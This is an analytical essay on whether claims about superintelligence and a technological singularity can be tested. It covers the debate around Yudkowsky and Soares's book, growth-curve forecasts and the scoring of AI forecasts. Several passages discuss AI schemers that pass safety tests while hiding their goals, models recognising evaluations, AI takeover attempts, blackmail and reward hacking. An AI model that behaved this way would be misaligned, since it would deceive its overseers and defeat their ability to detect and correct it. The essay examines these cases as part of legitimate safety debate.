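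An unprecedented event can also have familiar parts. Before July 1945 nobody had set off a nuclear explosion, and some physicists wondered whether one might ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues correctly calculated from known physics that it would not. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Both times, physicists applied existing evidence to a new situation, but in 1954 one of the assumptions they relied on was false.

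The philosopher David Roden comes closer to denying that anything can be learned in advance. In an abstract on "disconnection", his term for the break between humans and posthumans, Roden (2011) accepts that posthumans may be understandable in principle. But he argues that we cannot know how the break might occur, or judge it ethically, without becoming posthuman or witnessing it. He infers that people who want to understand posthuman life have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman, and that anyone who does not commit to engineering posthumanity is rejecting its value without knowing what it is.

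However, if nobody can judge posthuman life in advance, committing to create it is just as uninformed as rejecting it. Waiting is easier to undo, though, since a society that waits can still create posthuman life later. Roden allows that precaution, if anything, might justify holding back. The most prominent recent case for holding back starts, like his argument, from the difficulty of learning about such minds before they exist.

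### A test that nobody can repeat

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried to kill us, so it must never try. Engineers can test methods for aligning an AI (giving it goals that are safe for people) only Before, but those methods have to work After, on the first try. Adler, reviewing the book, says this might make alignment a "one-strike-and-you're-out" science. When a test pilot dies, other people can study the crash, but if engineers fail to align a superintelligence, there might be nobody left to study what went wrong.

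*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's online supplement, uses an analogy to explain why tests on weaker systems might mislead. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so you can learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with a real army.

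A tester could try to convince an AI that it already has an army. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for this differs from one that sees a real opportunity, and that being told you have a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. Engineers might instead read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do if it believed it could win. They would need a theory of how its mind works, and nobody would have tested that theory on a mind that really could win. If the AI designs its own successors, the theory has to cover them too.

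Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't claim that evidence from before the transition is worthless. They claim that it supports a belief about later systems only together with something else:

(finding about weak systems) and (theory of how minds change as they grow stronger) imply (belief about strong systems)

Although engineers can test the finding as often as they like, they can test the theory only on AI no stronger than today's.

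The supplement illustrates the danger with Newton's mechanics. In its example, aliens offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to a distant planet at nearly the speed of light, and will destroy us if we fail. Scientists who have just discovered Newton's laws have a great many successful predictions behind them, and only a few small anomalies, such as the drift in Mercury's orbit, suggest that anything is wrong. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is accurate to better than one part in ten thousand at 1 per cent of the speed of light, but at 90 per cent the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives.

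This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about strong systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves predict that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, whatever the training. Their evidence comes from present AIs and biological evolution, so they also rely on an untested theory of how minds change as they grow stronger.

They could answer that failure is often easier to predict than success. Someone who doesn't know the combination to a four-digit lock can still predict that a random guess will fail, and will be right 9,999 times in 10,000. This answer works if training an AI is like guessing a combination. If training is more like cutting a key for a lock that the locksmith can examine, ignorance about the final result is no reason to expect disaster.

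### What evidence from chatbots can support

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with natural selection, which shaped our ancestors to survive and reproduce but left people with a taste for ice cream that nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and colleagues answer that selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains present AIs, adjusts all the numbers that determine how a network behaves. They think training more closely resembles a human upbringing. If everyone around a child considers lending money at interest immoral, the child will very probably grow up thinking so too.

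On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that developers adjust all those numbers using a simple score and a simple update rule, both short enough to fit into DNA. The reader has a point that developers can change every number without knowing which changes would produce a particular motive. But the reply doesn't show how closely the result matches what developers wanted, which people can measure in existing systems.

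Barnett and colleagues find it significant that AIs rarely form murderous plots, because millions of people were using them every day in situations absent from the training data, often giving them new tools and powers. Writing in November 2025, they added that OpenAI's language models had become dramatically easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5, because the company released each version, observed what went wrong and fixed it. They compare suspecting a friendly AI to suspecting a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

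The comparison leaves out the difference between Before and After. The co-worker could poison the office today, and we trust him partly because people have had such opportunities for centuries and very few have taken them. A 2025 chatbot was not capable of taking over the world, so its good conduct is good evidence of how it behaves without that opportunity, but weaker evidence of how a later system would behave with it.

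Yudkowsky and Soares face a similar problem with their own evidence. Besides the cheating and flattery already mentioned, their list of worrying incidents includes Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, several models choosing to let a person die in a scenario that Anthropic invented, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion and suicide. If misbehaviour in weak systems makes the theory more probable, then good behaviour in weak systems must make it less probable, at least slightly. They may argue that one incident of blackmail is stronger evidence than a thousand polite conversations, because training rewarded politeness, but they can't count the incidents as evidence and ignore the conversations.

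Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is human rather than alien, but that distinction matters less than they suggest. Another reader pointed out on the forum that a human who became superintelligent might also be disastrous for everyone else, because his preferences would differ from theirs. For safety, where the bad behaviour comes from matters less than whether it becomes more or less common as systems grow stronger.

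A third reader, who wanted to deny Yudkowsky credit for predicting such failures, gave an example of a finding that has lasted. In 1998 two researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, earning a reward on part of each circle and no penalty on the rest. In 2004 researchers rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, and it learned to drive forward along a straight section and then reverse.

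Language models that cheat on coding tasks exploit their scoring in much the same way. The reader's point was that researchers knew about this behaviour long before Yudkowsky wrote about it, but the example also supports the idea that lessons can transfer, since one from a program that could barely ride a bicycle held for systems that write software. The lesson was general, however. Nobody in 1998 could have worked out from the circles which coding tests a model would cheat on, or how to stop it. It is useful to know that a powerful AI will probably exploit a badly chosen goal, but this doesn't tell us how to choose a good one.

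### Gradual growth and sudden jumps

The aliens in the story about Newton allow only one delivery, at nearly the speed of light. Suppose they also allowed slower practice runs. The cargo's true kinetic energy would exceed Newton's figure by 0.8 per cent at 10 per cent of the speed of light, by 7 per cent at 30 per cent, and by 24 per cent at 50 per cent. Scientists would see the error grow and could correct the theory before anybody's life depended on it. Physicists who measured fast electrons in the early 1900s did notice that Newton's mechanics was failing.

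Barnett and colleagues expect AI to allow such practice runs. They think AIs will spend a long time about as powerful as Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. During that time, people would observe problems and correct them. They make the same argument about genetic engineering, which might eventually produce people capable of defeating everyone else, but only after generations of milder enhancement. Lawfare's review of the book likewise lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

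Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, made a more detailed case in the LessWrong discussion of *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*. He replaced the single Bob with a long series of Bobs. The early ones do the work of interns, later ones manage teams of other Bobs, and one eventually becomes mayor of a real town, then governs a province. For the argument about a single test to hold, all these Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak considers that possible but highly unlikely. He expects people who fail at alignment to fail many times, with growing damage, before any failure could kill everyone.

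How many generations people can learn from depends on how fast abilities grow:

number of generations = doubling time × log₂(Y/X) / time between releases

Here X is the level of ability at which serious failures begin to appear, and Y is the level at which an AI could take over. Barak measured ability by the length of task that AIs can complete, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks over time. He estimated that this length grows roughly fourfold a year, or doubles every six months. If Y is 64 times X, going from X to Y would take six doublings, or three years. With a new generation of AIs every four months, people would get to observe nine generations in that time. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, the six doublings would take about three months, so one generation could be harmless and the next able to take over.

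The length of this period matters to some readers of the case for doom. A commenter on *The problem*, a LessWrong post that sets out that case, thought that three years of working with nearly human AIs would make a takeover look about three times less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and compare AIs to young dragons that people want to enslave. They argue that however long the dragons take to mature, they will then look at each other, nod and roast you. Barnett and colleagues object that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that slow growth would help.

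One of Barak's opponents argued that even if the path from Before to After is continuous, people still need to apply lessons from one to the other. People learn from a failure only if they survive it, so somebody eventually has to rely on a method in conditions where its failure would be fatal. Another contributor answered that this might not be so hard, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia despite the different conditions. An argument this general can't show whether AI is more like the machine or the spaceship.

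A third contributor described the problem as a game that people can play many times but lose only once. Aligning one superintelligence doesn't help if the method fails on the next. Suppose each new generation has a 5 per cent chance of a fatal failure. The chance of getting through ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and it falls further with each new one. But if people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk from the next, the total risk stays below 10 per cent however many generations follow. A slow transition is therefore safe only if people learn faster than the danger grows.

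A method could work equally well on every generation of AI and still be unsafe, because the same small error can do more harm in a more capable system. Similarly, a compass that is wrong by one degree puts a ship about 17 metres off course after a kilometre and 17 kilometres off course after a thousand. Another participant in Barak's discussion argued that a weak AI whose goals nearly match ours does vaguely helpful things, while an AI with the same small mismatch that was capable of taking over might pursue its goals until no people were left.

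### When good behaviour stops being informative

The case for learning from each generation also assumes that failures will be visible, and a contributor to Barak's discussion explained why they might not be. Suppose that some AIs are schemers, meaning that they secretly pursue their own goals and behave well only to avoid correction, and that they can hide this reliably long before they are capable of a takeover. Researchers could then study only the schemers too weak to hide, and would have to extrapolate from them to far more capable AIs, even if abilities rose smoothly in between.

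Suppose a well-intentioned AI passes a safety test 95 per cent of the time, while a weak scheming AI passes it 30 per cent of the time because it hides its aims badly. A pass then multiplies the odds that the AI is well-intentioned rather than scheming by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If a strong schemer recognises the test and also passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. We may therefore learn more about the aims of weaker systems than of stronger ones, even though the weaker systems are less like the dangerous one.

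Barak said he and his colleagues had published a paper reporting some tendency towards covert behaviour in existing models, which he took as a sign that people can detect the problem early. A participant who had evidently worked on the same paper disagreed about what would happen next, expecting the observed rate to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests and developers train them harder against misbehaviour. That would look like progress whether or not the tendency had gone.

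Behaviour can also change abruptly when its cause changes smoothly. Another contributor imagined an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and that acts once it believes the chance has reached 23 per cent. For 22 days it does nothing wrong, and on the 23rd it tries to take over. A cautious company might trick the AI into thinking its chance is five points higher than it is. The AI would then act on day 18, with a real chance of 18 per cent, and the company would very probably catch it. The contributor wasn't sure which experiments the company should run after that.

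Barak answered that there would be many copies of an AI, made by several companies, and some would get caught trying unless they regarded detection as infinitely bad. If each of 100 copies independently has a 2 per cent chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. But copies of the same model may reason alike and all decide to wait, so 100 of them could provide little more evidence than one. Models trained in different ways by different companies provide a better test.

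Barak also accused an opponent of holding a view that no evidence could change. The opponent had suggested that superintelligence might come from scaling up present methods or from some new approach, and Barak said that no observation could test the danger from an unknown breakthrough that made today's safety methods useless. Popper's argument applies here, because nobody can say in advance what a new approach would be. Still, a person can take that possibility seriously and respond to evidence. Suppose someone gives present methods a 70 per cent chance of leading to superintelligence and a new approach 30 per cent, and thinks that either would bring a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If good results with present methods persuade him that their risk is only 10 per cent, his overall estimate should fall from 50 per cent to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50, or 22 per cent. No evidence about present methods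 could bring it below 15 per cent.

*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, describes Yudkowsky and Soares as "persistently unable to update their priors". When Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change his opponents' expectations, one of them named two possible results. Models would have to almost never fail safety tests within their abilities, or researchers would have to understand completely how GPT-2 Small works (a language model from 2019, tiny by later standards). This person said that either result would substantially change their expectations, though probably not their overall view. That can be reasonable, because someone who moves from 95 per cent confidence in disaster to 90 per cent has roughly halved the odds, from 19 to 1 to 9 to 1, but still expects disaster.

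The participants also made predictions about the time before any takeover. Barak wrote that if we are on a path to extinction, the harm that AIs cause will grow roughly exponentially along the way. A forecaster who answered him also expected fairly continuous progress, but too fast for a failed takeover attempt of a certain kind to come before a successful one. In such an attempt, an AI would scheme against the company that made it, take over its data centre or win its leaders' trust, and do further damage before being caught and shut down. He said that several such incidents would give people a chance to learn to control AIs of that strength. People could observe incidents like these while there was still time to act, provided they had agreed beforehand on what counts as scheming, since an AI that breaks into a computer to finish an assigned task may have no plans against its makers.

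## Do the growth curves behind the singularity make predictions that can fail?

How much people can learn from weaker AIs depends on how fast AI abilities grow. Advocates of a singularity often argue from a curve that fits past growth. Such a curve gives a figure for each year before the singularity, so people can check it without waiting for a superintelligence.

### Three laws of growth

Let N be anything that grows, such as the number of people or the speed of computers. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, sets out three laws, which differ in how the speed of growth, dN/dt, depends on N:

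- Exponential: dN/dt = N/T, so N = N₀e^(t/T)
- Logistic: dN/dt = (N/T)(1 − N/M), so N = M/(1 + e^((h − t)/T))
- Hyperbolic: dN/dt = N²/C, so N = C/(s − t)

T is a fixed length of time, N₀ is the value of N at time zero, M is a ceiling, h is the date when N reaches half the ceiling, C is a constant, and s is the date of the singularity.

Under exponential growth, N always takes the same time to double. Logistic growth starts out almost the same but slows as N approaches a ceiling, which gives an S-shaped curve. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose N starts at 1 and first doubles in ten years. An exponential curve reaches 4 after 20 years and 8 after 30. A hyperbolic curve reaches 4 after 15 years, 8 after 17.5, and infinity after 20.

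For the hyperbola, 1/N = (s − t)/C, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at time s, when N becomes infinite. For an exponential, 1/N loses the same fraction of its value each year and never reaches zero, so N stays finite. A logistic curve can't reach infinity because it never passes M.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) points out that many advocates argue only for exponential growth. To name a date for the singularity, they need a reason other than the shape of the curve, such as their estimate of the computing power a mind requires.

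Walsh also objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This makes the claim hard to test. Any quantity that keeps rising will rise exponentially on some scale, so the claim can fail only if whoever makes it chooses the scale beforehand. But taking logarithms does not remove the infinity from a hyperbola, so a claim of hyperbolic growth is harder to protect from failure by changing the scale.

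### Infinity in four years

In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, gave a short argument for hyperbolic growth. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines as capable as people do the research, they take two years to double their own speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next six months, and so on:

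2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. Ten doublings take just under four years and make the machines about a thousand times faster. Infinitely many doublings would take exactly four years.

The argument assumes that everything needed for a doubling speeds up along with the machines' thinking. After 30 doublings, the machines would have 0.06 seconds to design the next computers, build them and move onto them. Light travels less than halfway round the Earth in that time. After 60 doublings, light could travel only 1.6 centimetres in the time available, so a signal could not cross an ordinary circuit board.

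Suppose instead that every doubling includes one month of factory work that nobody can shorten. The steps then never become shorter than a month, their sum is infinite, and growth settles into an exponential. But twelve doublings a year would still make the machines about 4,000 times faster each year. Physics therefore removes the infinity without showing that growth would be slow. (Yudkowsky has since declared everything he wrote before 2003 obsolete.)

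Walsh uses a similar series to reach the opposite conclusion. If a machine's first redesign adds half of its original intelligence, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence never more than doubles:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

In Yudkowsky's series the time per step halves, while in Walsh's the gain per step halves. We can't tell from arithmetic which is closer to the truth. Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that their intelligence would grow at a runaway pace.

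### The population of November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a hyperbola for the number of people on Earth. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster per head instead of slower. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) repeats their constants, which give

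N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The population becomes infinite when t is 2026.87, or about Friday, 13 November 2026, the date in the paper's title. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

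For the start of 2020, the formula gives 179/6.87^0.99, or about 27 billion people, but the actual number was about 7.8 billion. For the middle of 2023, it gives about 54 billion, compared with 8.06 billion in the World Bank data that Yakovenko uses. Moving the singularity to 2032 to allow for the margin of error, while keeping the other constants, still gives about 20 billion people for 2023, so it was clear before November 2026 that the prediction had failed.

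Writers disagree by decades about when the growth curve began to fail. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says the divergence began in the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says it became evident from the late 1970s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates it to about 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994.

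These dates differ mainly because one can check the formula against either the population's growth rate or its total. The formula requires the population to grow by 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, which is 1.6 per cent in 1965, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then slowed, so it fell below the required rate during the 1970s. But the total was still above the formula's figure. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives 4 billion people for 1975, when the formula gives 3.6 billion, so the total stayed ahead until about the mid-1990s. Checking the growth rate would therefore have exposed the problem about twenty years earlier.

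UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) calls the model exponential, but an exponential model could not have produced a doomsday date.

### What the authors meant by doomsday

Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that the population would approach infinity if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years, but they did not expect this to happen. The conditional follows from the equation, and November 2026 did not refute it. The assumption that growth would continue in the same way did fail.

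Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, considers von Foerster's paper tongue-in-cheek and thinks it was meant to argue that society needed a way to regulate its population. The three authors called this a "peoplo-stat", after the thermostat, and said it would have to cut the birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. This doesn't show that people heeded the warning, since rising living standards and better contraception could have lowered birth rates without it.

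They were more confident about the accuracy of their method, calculating that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko's data cast doubt on this. The curve he fits to the population up to 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, while his curve for 1700 to 2000 does so in 2030. A forecaster in 1700 could have fitted the past very well and still predicted a date 1,100 years later than the newer curve does. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

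A hyperbola can also fail for reasons within the theory behind it. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve from an equation in which the growth rate per head contains the factor e^(Ky), where y is the population and K is a positive constant. When Ky is small, this factor is nearly 1 + Ky, and using that approximation gives a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. But Ky is no longer small as that date approaches. At Ky = 0.1 the approximation gives 1.10 instead of 1.11, while at Ky = 2 it gives 3 instead of 7.4. The curve is therefore least reliable near the date when it becomes infinite. However, the exact factor is larger than the approximate one, so this failure alone gives no reason to expect growth to slow.

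Yakovenko repairs the hyperbola by replacing s − t with √((s − t)² + τ²), where τ is 32 years. This barely changes the curve far from the singularity, but it keeps the denominator from reaching zero. On the new curve, the population peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion and then falls. This is a new prediction that could fail, so in Lakatos's terms the repair is more than an excuse. The prediction may well fail soon, because the population has lately been growing by about 70 million a year and at that pace will pass 8.23 billion before 2030.

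### More milestones in one year than in a century

Growth curves are harder to test when people disagree about what to count. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), the physicist Theodore Modis considers a list of major turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. He compiled the data himself, and Kurzweil used them in *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis writes that if the exponential pattern continued, 2025 would contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century.

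Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all milestones are about equally important, so shorter gaps mean more change. In his exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last, and the gap that follows is about 2.1 times shorter. The shrinking gaps add up to a finite time, as they do in Yudkowsky's series, so growth that is exponential from one milestone to the next is hyperbolic when plotted against calendar time.

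The fit puts the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they arrive every six days, and less than a year later the amount of change becomes infinite. Modis warns that this last date could easily be off by more than 20 years. He also fits a logistic pattern, which puts the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. He preferred the logistic fit because in 2012 he saw no obvious candidate for the milestone that the first fit put in 2009.

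Four milestones in 2025 would have been enough to exceed the twentieth century's total, since Modis's list has at most three for that century. The first, dated 1900, covers modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. The second, dated 1950, includes DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy. The third, dated 1995, consists of the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Each of the four new milestones would have had to matter as much as one of these groups.

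I doubt that anyone looking back at 2025 would find four milestones, but the term is too loosely defined for that year to be a clear test. An enthusiast could name four AI systems released in 2025 and call each a turning point. Modis's formula wouldn't settle whether they count, because it measures the change a milestone brings only by the time until the next one, and that time depends on which events people choose to count. Modis acknowledges that nobody can know how much change the latest milestone brought until another arrives. Advocates and critics could make a proper test by agreeing in advance on a measurable threshold, such as adoption of a technology by half of all households within five years.

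The data are also weak, as Modis himself says. He used fifteen timelines, only twelve of them independent. He supplied the dates for one and guessed the whole of another, and one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted for his class. The timelines contained 302 events, which he grouped into 28 milestones.

Modis wonders whether the acceleration is an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones beside the internet, he asked whether people a thousand years from now will know what either was. Historians could test this by compiling similar lists from encyclopaedias published in 1800 and 1900. If the milestones in each list cluster near its publication date, the clustering comes from memory and can't be used to predict the future.

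### Artefacts and S-curves

Such curves are relevant to the first two options of the 2023 trilemma, that a singularity is either a mathematical artefact or a metaphor. One of its examples of an artefact is water going down a drain. The water's speed is roughly a constant divided by its distance from the centre, so the formula gives an infinite speed at the centre, which no real water reaches. The population curve is another good example, since the population was still finite on the date the curve gave for its singularity.

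But the water does speed up. If it moves at 10 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres from the centre, the formula gives a metre a second at 1 centimetre. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly accepts that physical limits rule out infinite machine intelligence, but expects it to grow far beyond human levels first. According to the trilemma, he must mean "singularity" either literally or metaphorically, and can't have it both ways. This is an objection to his vocabulary, since machines would not have to become infinitely capable to become a thousand times as capable as people.

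The trilemma's objection to the metaphor is that the data fit a levelling curve equally well. That depends on how similar logistic and exponential curves are at first, which Modis calculates. When a logistic process has covered a fraction p of the way to its ceiling, the exponential it first resembled is higher by the fraction p/(1 − p). At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the exponential is about 1 per cent higher, a difference that ordinary measurement errors would hide. At 13 per cent it is 15 per cent higher, and at the halfway point it is twice as high.

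So early data don't show whether a ceiling is near. This supports the trilemma's claim that present trends fail to establish a singularity, but the two curves can still be tested because they give very different figures later. Knowing that every growth process has a ceiling doesn't help a sceptic much unless he also knows how high it is.

Modis tries to estimate that height. He argues that a process doesn't seriously affect society until it has covered roughly a tenth of its growth, and that once it does, at most a 14-fold increase remains. Transistors are a counterexample. By 1989, when computers were already in offices everywhere, Intel's best chip had about a million transistors. Thorstad reports that by 2022 the best circuits had 114 billion.

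The ceiling of an S-curve can also depend heavily on which data a forecaster uses. Modis's S-curve for world population since 1900 levels off this century. When he fits one to the population since the time of Christ, it reaches a ceiling of 1,750 billion people around 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent.

The sceptics' logistic curves can fail too, though some of their forecasts have succeeded. Modis used data up to 1988 to predict that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of American deaths, and later figures matched his forecast. But he wrongly thought that American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, and that use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent. More than 90 per cent of Americans are now online, as are most people in the rest of the world. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to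 rise less than eightfold after 2012. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion, so he was predicting fewer than 25 billion. Thorstad's figure of 114 billion is much higher, but it is for the best circuits from any maker, whereas Modis counted only Intel's processors.

### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. But he says no one has given good reasons to expect their intelligence to then grow exponentially or hyperbolically for long. Some advocates assume extremely fast growth. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. At 2 per cent growth a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

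One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, so companies had to spend far more to keep up the pace.

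Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. There are physical limits too, since the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research that found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction improved only linearly while the computing power applied to them grew exponentially. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

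The chess result depends on the scale used, as Walsh warned. If a program gains 100 Elo points a year, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows by 78 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. But Thorstad is right that advocates who expect a vast increase in intelligence need to say what they are measuring and why more of it would let a machine design better machines.

Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that the same relationship would hold through many generations of machines.

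Thorstad leaves aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously, and refers readers to the economist William Nordhaus. One simple version is easy to check. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 closely followed a hyperbola with the time remaining squared:

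output = C/(s − t)²

On this curve, output grows at a rate of 2/(s − t) a year, which must keep rising. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s but has averaged nearer 3 per cent since 1973, so the old curve has failed. That doesn't rule out a new acceleration from a new cause, like the one Yakovenko finds in population after 1700.

### The number that would decide it

Runaway growth could still happen even if new ideas become harder to find, because better machines could also do more research. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. If we measure AI ability by how much research the AIs can do in a year, we can let r be the number of times that ability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research and nothing else slows them down.

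For ability to double, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Once it has doubled, the AIs also work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the results are:

| r | Length of successive doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Exponential growth |
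| 2 | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | Infinite after 6.8 years |
| No limit | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite after 4 years |

The last row is Yudkowsky's series, in which ideas never become harder to find. In the row above it, ideas do become harder to find, and each doubling takes 41 per cent more research than the one before, but growth still runs away because the AIs' pace doubles each time. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for a singularity already allow for falling research productivity. His examples from drugs and farming therefore can't settle the question unless they show that r is below 1 for AI research.

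His figures for Moore's law can even support the other side. Over 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. Transistors therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. But r counts doublings of research ability, and a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research. On these figures, growth would run away only if each doubling of transistors let machines do at least 15 per cent more research. Thorstad's point about computing power and performance is a reason to doubt that such gains would continue.

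Even if r is above 1 today, it may fall as the easy improvements run out, and a bottleneck such as the month of factory work would stop the doublings from getting ever shorter. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

Before machines do all the research, researchers can try to estimate r from records of research effort and progress. If machines later take over the research, the doubling times provide a more direct test. If the first doubling takes two years, the third would take eight years with an r of 0.5 but one year with an r of 2.

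## How do forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive differ, and how have they done?

Anyone who trusts a doubling time can use it to predict a date, and people have published dates for human-level or superhuman AI since 1950. The objection that nothing learned before the transition applies after it is not a problem for these forecasts, because they use evidence from before the transition to predict when it will begin. Suppose Ann uses data on chips, budgets and test results to predict in 2026 that machines will probably outdo people at all office work by the end of 2035, an event that would begin the transition. On the first day of 2036, anybody can check whether she was right. The exception is an arrival that kills everyone, since some forecasts would be right but nobody would be left to check them.

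### Scoring a date

The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives superhuman AI a 0.6 probability of arriving by the end of 2035, and another gives it 0.1. If it doesn't arrive by then, the first scores 0.6², or 0.36, and the second scores 0.1², or 0.01. If it does, the first scores 0.4², or 0.16, and the second scores 0.9², or 0.81. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25.

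Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 and says so can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If he says 0.9 to get attention, he can expect 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33.

The arrival of superhuman AI is a single event, and a single score proves little because things with a 40 per cent chance often happen. Researchers therefore score forecasters on smaller events along the way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. One question was about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that the superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts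 in the field 8.6 per cent. Those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than always answering 0.5.

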